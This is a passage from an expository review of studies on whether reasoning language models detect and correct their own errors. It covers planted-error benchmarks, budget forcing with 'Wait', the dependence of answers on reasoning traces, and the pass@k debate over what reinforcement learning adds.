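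d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested DeepSeek-R1 as well, but their figures for it conflict. Their main text puts its shift rate on the MATH-500 problems at 0.00% to 0.25%, while their detailed results put it at 4.70% to 5.17%. The higher range is more credible, since it comes with counts of about 200 shifts in every 4,000 traces. R1 was also right only about 54% of the time, compared with 98.4% for its updated version on MATH500 in the MiroMind team's count. The prompt's 750-token limit or the strict answer format probably held it back, so neither rate is a good guide to how R1 normally behaves.

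### Forced reconsideration

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that models rarely reached the right answer when they shifted their reasoning unprompted, but that prompting them to reconsider often helped. They queried the models again after the first response, adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%.

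The study's counts imply that the model corrected 23.3% of its wrong answers and changed 22.8% of its right ones to wrong ones. With nearly equal rates, revision helps only a model that is wrong more than half the time, as this one was. At a starting accuracy of 80%, the same rates would lower accuracy to about 66%. Corrections outnumbered new errors by about two to one (50,574 to 23,500), whereas solving the problems again from scratch would have produced roughly equal numbers. Either the request or the room for another 750 tokens made the second response better. A second query without the request could have distinguished these explanations, but the study doesn't report one.

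The larger models gave mixed results. On the samples tested, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 55.1% to 61.1%. Llama 3.1-8B's fell from 44.2% to 40.0%, because it corrected 22% of its wrong answers but changed 37% of its right answers to wrong ones.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro recommend asking for reconsideration when a model is uncertain, which they measured by how widely it spread probability over possible next tokens. In a slightly larger set of the smallest model's mathematics responses, accuracy rose by 15.4 points for the most uncertain fifth and by 5.8 points for the rest. But the model also had more errors to fix among the uncertain responses, where it was wrong 80% of the time, compared with 64% for the rest. Applying the same fix and break rates to both groups predicts gains of about 14 and 7 points, so uncertainty itself may have added little. Once they accounted for whether the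 first answer was right, uncertainty had no clear effect in this set, though a smaller test with other wordings did find one.

### Recovering from a wrong start

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier point in the trace, the first reasoning step. They counted everything before the first "Alternatively" as this step, since the word often marks a change of approach. They sampled 64 traces per problem from two small reasoning models on 60 AIME problems, then made each model answer from its first step alone. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, final accuracy was 40% lower on average when this early answer was wrong, and Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

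Liao and colleagues conclude that reasoning models' ability to correct themselves is overstated. The correlation is weak support for this, because an early answer can be wrong only because the derivation is unfinished. Problem difficulty also matters. They left out problems that a model always or never solved and sorted the rest into three difficulty bands, but problems within a band can still differ a lot.

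Liao and colleagues' benchmark, LaBoR, is more informative because it compares the same problems with and without a bad start. It pairs 53 hard contest problems with flawed first steps written by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Eight models continued from these steps as if the steps were their own. Most scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower than when they began from the question alone, but the best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored no lower. The benchmark includes only first steps from which two smaller models failed to recover, which should have made recovery look harder than usual. The modest losses suggest that much of the 40% gap reflects the difficulty of the problems, although the models also had less accuracy to lose on problems this hard.

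A nearly complete solution with a wrong result did much more damage. Liao and colleagues took the summary that followed a correct trace, removed the sentences that directly stated the answer, and changed any remaining instances of the answer by 1 or 10. They then placed this text at the start of a new trace, followed by "Alternatively".

| Model | Accuracy after unaltered text | Accuracy after altered text |
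|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote about 1,100 more tokens after the altered text and usually failed to recover. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,100 and recovered more often, but it also ended up wrong more than a quarter of the time after a correct solution. Neither model was good at distinguishing correct solutions from altered ones, which determines whether revision improves accuracy. The altered solutions are unusual, though, because they contain correct reasoning followed by a number that doesn't result from it.

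### Superficial checks and richer ones

Reflection can fail because it repeats the earlier reasoning instead of looking for a fault in it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning, mostly from R1, into 17 types. Experts labelled about 10,000 of the steps and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the rest. The most common type of reflection was a simple check for errors. R1 worked out why an attempt had failed, or changed its strategy as a result, much less often. Gemini agreed less well with the experts on some of these rare types, so their exact frequencies are uncertain.

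Chen and colleagues looked at the checks that R1 and Alibaba's QwQ make after reaching an initial answer. R1's checks fixed five wrong answers, all by correcting the format. QwQ's fixed none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

To test whether better reflection would help, they took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after the first wrong answer, then used instructions and worked examples to get the model to identify the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The model then reached the right answer in 43 cases, or about 69%. This is good evidence that the models could have solved many of these problems, but that their usual checks didn't lead them to the right answer.

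The 69.3% fix rate is much weaker evidence that richer reflection would raise overall accuracy. All 62 original answers were wrong, so the experiment could not measure how often the same instructions might lead a model to abandon a right answer. Chen and colleagues also did not report how many of the 62 problems the models would have solved on a plain second attempt. In the LEAF researchers' side experiment, Qwen3-8B solved roughly a third to a half of the problems it had failed just by trying again. Those were different problems, but retrying may also explain a fair part of the 69.3%.

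Newer models may also check their work better. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on MiniMax-M2, which averaged 431 steps per trace, compared with 139 for R1. Unlike in the earlier models, a larger share of checking steps in its traces was correlated with right answers. This doesn't show that the checking caused the right answers, and MiniMax-M2 still rarely identified the cause of an error.

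If many checks only repeat earlier work, removing them should barely reduce accuracy. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that models usually give the first word of a reflection a lower probability when the reflection only affirms earlier work. So they blocked "wait" whenever the model gave it a low probability, which shortened the output of five reasoning models by 8.4% to 18.7% with almost no change in accuracy.

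Their method leaves the more probable uses of "wait" in place, so it doesn't show that all reflection is unnecessary. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer removed far more text and did lower its accuracy. Together, these tests suggest that a minority of reflections provide most of the benefit, and that a model's own probabilities help identify them.

### Repairs before the first answer

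The biggest limitation of counting candidate answers is that it misses any corrections the model makes before its first candidate. In *First Try Matters*, the text before the first candidate made up 59% to 85% of the average trace. On the 2025 AIME, the updated R1 wrote about 11,800 tokens before its first candidate, which could include many mistakes and repairs.

On the remainder problem, a model might multiply 4 × 6 × 8, write 182, correct it to 192 and then give the remainder as 3. The extracting model would list 3 as a correct first candidate and record no correction. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro searched the whole trace, but they looked for changes of plan, and their guidelines for human judges excluded minor arithmetic corrections, so they would probably have missed this one too. They acknowledge that a model may revise its reasoning without writing any cue, which only a study of its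 internal activity could detect.

Chen and colleagues give an example of a larger repair. R1 was working on a geometry problem that came with code for drawing the figure. It calculated from the code that the whole triangle had an area of 81, but the problem gave the area of one part as 288. R1 wrote that the coordinates were only for drawing and started over. If R1 had not yet stated an answer, everything up to its eventual answer would be a single first try in a count of candidate answers.

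This makes the gains from reinforcement learning harder to interpret. The smaller MiroMind model's first candidates improved by 7.7 points, but the model may have made fewer mistakes or repaired more of them before stating an answer. None of these studies counted the errors made and repaired within the derivation, which would be necessary to distinguish the two explanations.

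## Inserting errors and pauses into a model's reasoning

When experimenters insert an error into a model's reasoning, they know exactly where it is and can check whether the model recovers. This can reveal repairs that they would miss by only counting revisions. Running the same problem with and without the error also controls for the problem's difficulty.

A model can reach the right final answer without correcting an inserted error. In one example, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts into the model's reasoning the claim that the Golgi apparatus is the main site of energy production in cells. The model might object that this happens in mitochondria, or it might follow the claim to a wrong answer. It might also reach the right answer by ignoring the claim and reasoning correctly about mitochondria.

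### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench*, by the independent researcher Ken Tsui, presents each error in two ways. In one version, the user's message contains both a question and a wrong answer, such as "What is the answer of 1 + 1? The answer is 3." In the other, the user asks only the question, and the wrong answer appears at the start of the model's own reply. The blind spot compares how often the model ends up with the right answer:

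blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A value of 1 means that the model never recovers from the error in its own text, and 0 means that it recovers as often there as when the error is in the user's message. A model that fixes the error in the user's message evidently has the knowledge to fix it.

Tsui tested models on 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school word problems in which GPT-4.1 had planted a mistake, and 448 harder mathematics problems with real mistakes by another language model. On the word problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% when it was in the model's own text. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models answering without a reasoning trace. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. On the word problems, a 70-billion-parameter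 Llama trained on R1's traces recovered slightly more often from errors in its own text (91.6%) than from errors in the user's message (88.9%).

Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In several widely used sets of example responses, the median response contains no correction markers such as "Wait" or "However", but in two collections of reasoning traces, the median trace contains 30 and 170 of them, respectively. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, nearly all from non-mathematical sources, raised its recovery rate on the word problems from 1.9% to 36.3%.

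Adding "Wait" after the error worked even better. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three sets, with the error always in the model's own text.

| Ordinary model | No addition | With "Wait" | Reasoning counterpart | Accuracy of counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | same model, thinking mode | 84.3% |
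| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | same model, thinking mode | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.4% | 86.0% | same model, thinking mode | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8% | 85.6% | same model, thinking mode | 87.6% |

Inserting one word can't teach a model arithmetic, so the ordinary models must already have been able to fix most of these errors. This is good evidence that reasoning training partly teaches models to recheck their work.

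This is weaker evidence that training adds only the habit. The Qwen3 rows compare two modes of one model, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 had also learned from a reasoning model's traces, according to *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025). That leaves phi-4 as the cleanest comparison. All the models also had a limit of 1,024 tokens, which probably limited the reasoning models' performance most, since they normally write much more.

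The blind spot also partly measures whether a model keeps writing. In the 1 + 1 example, the model ended its reply right after "The answer is 3", before it could correct the error. Adding "Wait" makes the model continue, and putting the error in the user's message makes it write a new reply. Jeon and colleagues found that a new turn can help even when the user's message is empty.

### Planted errors and a model's own

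Tests with planted errors probably overstate how well models recover from their own. Tsui also took errors that small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models then reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 57.6% of another model's mistakes on the harder mathematics problems, but only 12.5% of its own on a mix of school and contest problems.

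Part of this gap arises because a model's own errors are concentrated on problems it finds hard. Planted errors also seem easier to notice, as in the training experiments with synthetic errors. Tsui accepts that the 64.5% figure applies to the test and does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

Reasoning models seem better at recovering from their own failures, at least in mathematics. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) looked at responses containing at least one detected failure. On MATH-500, 40.8% of such responses by reasoning models still ended in the right answer, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary models did better (24.5% against 11.1%). The models produced these failures themselves rather than having them inserted, so the two kinds of model may have been recovering from quite different mistakes.

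### Ordinary models that recover unprompted

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* that ordinary models recover from errors more than the blind spot would suggest. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then altered a detail in this opening, such as a decimal point or an operator, and the original model continued as if it had written the altered text itself.

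In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered text used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated with 1.5, then wrote, "However, the problem states she receives 1.2 times her regular rate", and corrected the result. An error like this contradicts the question, so a model can find it by rereading the question, without redoing any mathematics.

The researchers also had every model continue from altered openings that another model had written.

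| Model | GSM8K, no alteration | GSM8K, own opening altered | GSM8K, other model's opening altered | MATH-500, no alteration | MATH-500, own opening altered | MATH-500, other model's opening altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% | 75.0% | 52.2% | 51.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% | 85.1% | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% | 85.5% | 61.6% | 50.8% |
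| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% | 91.9% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

On MATH-500, the two ordinary models came fairly close to QwQ. Llama kept 70% of its normal accuracy, Qwen 63% and QwQ 72% when their own openings were altered. Silver and colleagues conclude that reasoning training amplifies an ability that strong models already have. Their other results support this view less well. QwQ was more than 20 points ahead on GSM8K when it continued from its own opening, and R1 lost almost no accuracy on either test.

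R1 is also nearly ten times the size of the two ordinary models, so its lead may not come from reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3 is about as large as R1 and would be the natural comparison, but the researchers had no way to make it continue from a given opening. Tsui managed to do this, and V3 recovered from 56.7% of planted errors, compared with 90.8% for R1. The tests differ, but together they suggest that size alone doesn't explain R1's result.

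QwQ's fall from 66.4% to 24.0% on GSM8K shows that planted text can also make a reasoning model look worse than it is. Silver and colleagues noticed that QwQ used its usual self-questioning style only when the opening resembled its own writing. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have tied the ability to that style.

### Real errors and planted warnings

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, avoided the problem of artificial errors by using the models' own mistakes and inserting only the warnings. Four ordinary models, with 7 to 15 billion parameters, solved mathematics problems in numbered steps, stating after each step their confidence in it and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then identified the first wrong step in each failed solution. It had correctly identified that step in 85 of 100 separate solutions with known errors.

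The models' stated confidence barely changed when they made errors. At the first wrong step, average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors, and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors.

Theron then cut each solution just after the wrong step, changed the stated confidence to 95% or 10%, and had the model continue. In another condition, Theron left the stated confidence unchanged but added a sentence naming the wrong step, such as "Wait, I think Step 4 contains an error". To measure the harm from false alarms, Theron also changed the confidence after sound steps in correct solutions. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer.

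| Model | Wrong step, 95% confidence | Wrong step, 10% confidence | Wrong step, error pointed out | Sound step, 95% confidence | Sound step, 10% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

A low confidence score was enough to make the models reconsider, even without identifying the error. When the prompt also included an instruction to re-examine their work whenever confidence fell below 50%, Qwen, Llama and Phi-4 recovered nearly as often as when the text identified the wrong step. However, low scores also led them to abandon sound reasoning.

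This is the trade-off between fix rate and break rate again. For Llama, a low number adds 10.2 points after a wrong step and subtracts 13.0 after a sound one. If a separate program inserted the warnings, at least 56% of them would have to follow wrong steps for Llama to gain. The threshold is about 36% for Qwen and 67% for Mistral. *Self-Correction Bench* does not measure this loss, because every text in it contains an error, so "Wait" can only help.

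Theron concludes that the bottleneck is detecting errors rather than repairing them. The evidence on detection is strong, but repair was poor too. Even when the text named the wrong step, no model reached the right answer more than 43% of the time, although it could sometimes solve each of these problems. Theron's counts imply that Qwen answered correctly in about 61% of its ordinary attempts at this pool of problems. Starting again would therefore probably have worked better than repairing a flawed solution, unless the tested errors came mostly from the harder problems.

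A model's internal activity may also contain signs of error that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity, and it distinguished right traces from wrong ones very well. The models' stated confidence was almost the same for both. However, the researchers could not use the internal signal to fix the errors. Theron tested no reasoning models, so it is still unclear whether reinforcement learning makes a model better at detecting its own mistakes or only more likely to doubt its reasoning.

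### Budget forcing

Inserting "Wait" became popular through an early attempt to reproduce o1. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 reasoning traces from a Google model, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. They then used a method they called budget forcing to control how long the model reasoned. To shorten a trace, they inserted the marker that ends the model's thinking section. To lengthen one, they kept the model from writing that marker and usually added "Wait" instead.

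In the paper's example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After the added "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

Budget forcing raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The evidence that the word "Wait" matters is even weaker. When Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the marker twice, adding "Wait" raised the score by one problem, while adding "Hmm", "Alternatively" or nothing left it unchanged. On the 500 problems of MATH500, adding "Wait" twice left accuracy unchanged at 93.0%. The gains levelled off by the sixth forced continuation, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

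Wu tested the two parts of budget forcing separately and found that the rising curve came mostly from cutting traces short. Even ordinary models scored higher on the AIME as their length limit rose, because a tight limit forces a model to answer problems it hasn't finished. This is another reason not to treat OpenAI's thinking-time curve for o1 as evidence of self-correction.

Lengthening the traces by adding "Wait" had much less effect. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's traces scored 77.8% without it, and the same after one "Wait" and after two. The first "Wait" left 98.9% of its answers unchanged. The largest gain among the four models that Wu ran repeatedly was 3.3 points, or one problem. The *s1* model improved after its fourth "Wait" and got worse after its fifth because it kept changing its answer to a single problem.

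These results don't necessarily contradict the large effect of "Wait" in *Self-Correction Bench*, because the two studies tested different kinds of errors. Tsui gave the models errors that they could often fix, but without "Wait" they would have ended their reply and left the errors uncorrected. Wu let the models finish their own solutions first, so the remaining errors were ones they had already failed to notice.

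### Whether the answer depends on the trace

Correcting a reasoning trace can improve the answer only if the answer depends on the trace. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often give the right final answer even when their trace contains a planted error. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) studies how reinforcement learning with outcome rewards affects this dependence.

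Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), comes from cutting the trace short. They cut a trace of *T* tokens after each token *k*, make the model answer at once, and record the probability *p*ₖ of the answer that it gave after the full trace. They then compare each of these with *p*ₜ, the probability after all *T* tokens:

CIR = average over *k* of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*ₜ)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model is almost certain that the remainder is 3 before it multiplies anything, its CIR on the remainder problem is close to 0.

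The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks, including matrix puzzles, ciphers and geometry. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was more or less fixed before it wrote the trace. In an extreme case, after training on a number puzzle, Llama 3.2-3B wrote a trace that read only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

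To check whether the traces helped, they trained the same model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct answering scored about 5 points higher on average than reasoning. On tasks where either measure was high, reasoning scored 18 points higher.

CIR can understate how much the reasoning in a long trace matters. If a model works out its answer in the first tenth of a trace and spends the rest confirming it, most cuts don't change the answer and CIR is low, even though the early reasoning was essential. This would be a problem for large reasoning models, which often keep checking after their first candidate answer. It matters less here because the experiment with direct answers supports the same conclusion.

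Other strategies sometimes worked better than answering directly. On eight tasks with very low scores, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on worked traces from OpenAI's o3-mini. With 64 examples, CIR after reinforcement learning rose from about 0.05 to 0.4, and accuracy also ended higher. Outcome rewards alone had apparently led the model to a worse strategy that was easier to find, much as two-attempt training can produce a model that never revises. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also raised both measures, but accuracy stayed about the same.

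When Yu and colleagues trained with outcome rewards alone on the hardest level of MATH problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Harder mathematics is closer to what o1 is for, so the answers of o1-like models to hard problems probably do depend on their reasoning traces.

The reasoning can still be wrong even when the answer depends on it. One problem from this experiment asks for the area of a region bounded by two V-shaped lines. In the trace that Yu and colleagues print from the end of training, the model treats the region as a triangle with base 6 and height 1.5, and gets 4.5. The region is a square, but its area is also 4.5, so the checker would have given this trace full reward.

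## Comparing a base model with its reinforcement-trained version

Experiments with inserted text show how a trained model handles an error, but they can't show what the training changed. Researchers study that by comparing the trained model with its base model, which outsiders can do only with open models.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

In January 2025, DeepSeek publicly tested the idea behind o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights, with GRPO without first showing it any example traces. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, received rewards for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required markers. The prompt did not mention checking or revising, and the reward had no term for either.

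Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME and from about 55% to 90% on the hardest level of MATH problems. The model's responses also grew steadily longer. An early summary, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), gives the final AIME accuracy as 71.0%, apparently from the first version of the paper, and puts it level with an early o1.

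DeepSeek singled out one trace from partway through training. The problem was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*. The model squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree equation, then wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It went back to the original equation and squared both sides again. The steps before the pause are correct, and DeepSeek did not print the rest of the trace, so the excerpt shows the model starting over but not correcting a mistake.

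DeepSeek also counted the model's uses of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because longer responses contain more of most words, and the list includes "but" and "however", which often have nothing to do with checking. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The use of "wait" surged at about the same time, so the higher limit may partly explain the increase.

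R1-Zero shows that rewarding outcomes can produce long traces full of reflective language. It is a cleaner test than R1, which DeepSeek first fine-tuned on thousands of rewritten traces chosen partly because they included reflection and verification. DeepSeek cautions that R1's vivid reasoning style comes mostly from this engineering. Since OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether o1 had a similar first stage, o1 could resemble either model.

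### Behaviours present before training

Other researchers replied that base models already write such reflections. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) cites several studies that trace many reasoning behaviours to the base model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Base already wrote "Wait" about 0.3 times per response on AIME problems, and about 5.7 times after reinforcement learning.

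This matters because an outcome reward can reinforce a behaviour only if the behaviour occurs during training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested whether this explains why the same training helps some models far more than others. They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

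Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to look for four behaviours in the models' text: verifying a result, backtracking from a failing approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four much more often than the small Llama model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama showed them more often than the small one, but it still rarely backtracked.

Llama and Qwen could differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed Llama's behaviour directly. They fine-tuned it on Countdown traces in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet displayed chosen behaviours, then repeated the reinforcement learning, after which Llama did as well as Qwen. It did equally well when the traces displayed the behaviours but reached wrong answers. Traces of the same length filled with placeholder text left its accuracy at 30% to 35%. The benefit therefore came from the behaviours rather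 than from extra text or correct examples. When the model had started with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while the other two faded.

Gandhi and colleagues also got Llama to match Qwen by training it further on mathematical web pages selected for these behaviours. The result therefore depends less on Countdown examples, though Countdown was still the test. The game suits backtracking unusually well, because the player mostly tries combinations and can check each one with a single calculation. The behaviours may matter less in tasks where errors are harder to see.

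The result also helps explain why imitating corrections did so little in the two-attempt experiments. Imitation may be enough to give a model the habit of correcting itself, while reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts teaches it to use that habit well. Counting words can miss what a model has learned, though, because late in training Qwen stopped writing comments such as "which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

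### The pass@k dispute

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning mainly helps a model find answers its base model could already reach. They found that base models already produced the kinds of reasoning their trained versions used, and that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during training. Six popular algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, training on a stronger model's traces could add new patterns of reasoning.

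Their argument relies on pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A problem that the model solves on 1% of tries has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. Training can therefore raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 26%, and its average pass@256 is nearly 100%. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 95% and lowers it on the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 47.5% and average pass@256 falls to 50%.

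Later studies confirm that reinforcement learning usually raises pass@1 much more reliably than pass@256. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with ordinary RLVR to compare with their own method. The table includes the largest gain and largest loss at pass@256 among those five models.

| Study | Model | Test | pass@1, before and after | pass@256, before and after |
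|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH | 10.2%, 25.1% | 69.1%, 68.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2022–2025 | 10.3%, 19.8% | 61.6%, 61.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2022–2025 | 19.8%, 28.3% | 68.3%, 66.8% |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 0.0%, 10.0% | 12.2%, 36.7% |
| Cai and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 9.2%, 12.4% | 73.6%, 55.4% |

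The first three rows look more like a tie than a loss of ability. In Zhang and colleagues' data for Qwen3-4B, the trained model led by 8 to 10 points with up to 64 tries, and the lead disappeared only at 256. The last two rows show that the outcome can vary widely with the model and the test.

Some researchers respond that ordinary training stops too early or uses the wrong problems. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can increase the number of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues focus on the problems that a model always fails, which contribute nothing to GRPO training.

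Their method has three stages, which they repeat three times:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, which shows which problems it solves easily, rarely or never.
2. A stronger model writes traces for 20 problems near the limit of what the model can solve, and supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate them.
3. GRPO then trains the model on a range of problems chosen to include some hard ones and enough that it can already solve.

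Across the five models, this method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the base models left 538 problems unsolved in 256 tries. The method solved 226 of these but left 350 problems unsolved in total, which implies that it failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

This doesn't cleanly refute Yue and colleagues, because the stronger model's traces bring in outside information, and Yue and colleagues had already argued that such traces can extend what a model can do. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models, a distilled version of the updated R1, scored 15.2% on MATH500 and 0% on the 2024 AIME, but the same model averaged 81.4% in *First Try Matters* over five test sets that included both. A short length limit or a strict answer format could have caused the low scores. If so, some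 of the "new" solutions may come from the model learning to finish within the limit or format its answer correctly.

### Why coverage shrinks

Zhou explains the lost coverage as a sampling problem. If a model solves a problem on 1% of tries, a group of eight responses contains no right answer 92% of the time, so most updates do nothing to reinforce the rare solution. Updates from easier problems change the same weights and make the model more likely to use its usual approaches, so the rare solution can disappear before training reinforces it.

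To test this, Zhou changed GRPO to keep the model close to its original behaviour on risky problems, meaning those the base model failed in all eight sampled tries. Other problems got ordinary GRPO. On Omni-MATH, the change raised pass@1 from 25.1% with GRPO alone to 29.0%, and pass@256 from 68.3% to 73.0%. The improvement appeared in all three training runs, though all used the same base model.

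Zhou also stopped one GRPO run early. On a separate set of problems, pass@1 was 25.0% at both step 300 and step 1,000, while pass@256 fell from 70.2% to 68.4%. The last 700 steps apparently reduced coverage somewhat without making single answers more accurate. The more detailed counts of lost problems are less reliable, because Zhou reports more lost problems in one subset than in the whole set.

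Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of lost coverage. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) reports similar losses after supervised fine-tuning. In one task, a model had to follow a path through a small network to a target, starting with a choice between two branches. The training examples showed the right branch without showing how to find it. Pass@1 improved throughout training, but pass@k for large *k* rose and then fell. The trained model was about as confident when it chose the wrong branch as when it chose the right one.

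When the examples instead traced the path backwards from the target, there was no branch to choose, and the losses disappeared. Reinforcement learning on the same task showed the same contrast. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a model loses coverage when its training contains choices with no visible reason behind them. They recovered part of it without retraining by forcing more variety in the first tokens of the response. The model could therefore still produce at least some of the lost solutions, but had become unlikely to start on them.

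### What pass@k can establish

A high pass@k shows that a base model can produce the right answer to a problem at a non-negligible rate. If it does so through sound reasoning, reinforcement learning didn't have to create the ability from nothing. This is useful, but the inference from pass@k to ability has several gaps.

Some right answers come from luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 256 tries about 23% of the time. A base model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Cai and colleagues cite work that is more favourable to RLVR when the measure examines the reasoning as well as the answer.

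Pass@k can also hide a large improvement in skill. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It solves the whole problem on only 0.6% of tries, but its pass@256 is about 79%. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, the model solves the problem on 60% of tries. Judged by pass@256, the base model already had most of the ability, even though the trained model is far more accurate at each step. The same would apply if the improvement came from noticing and repairing errors.

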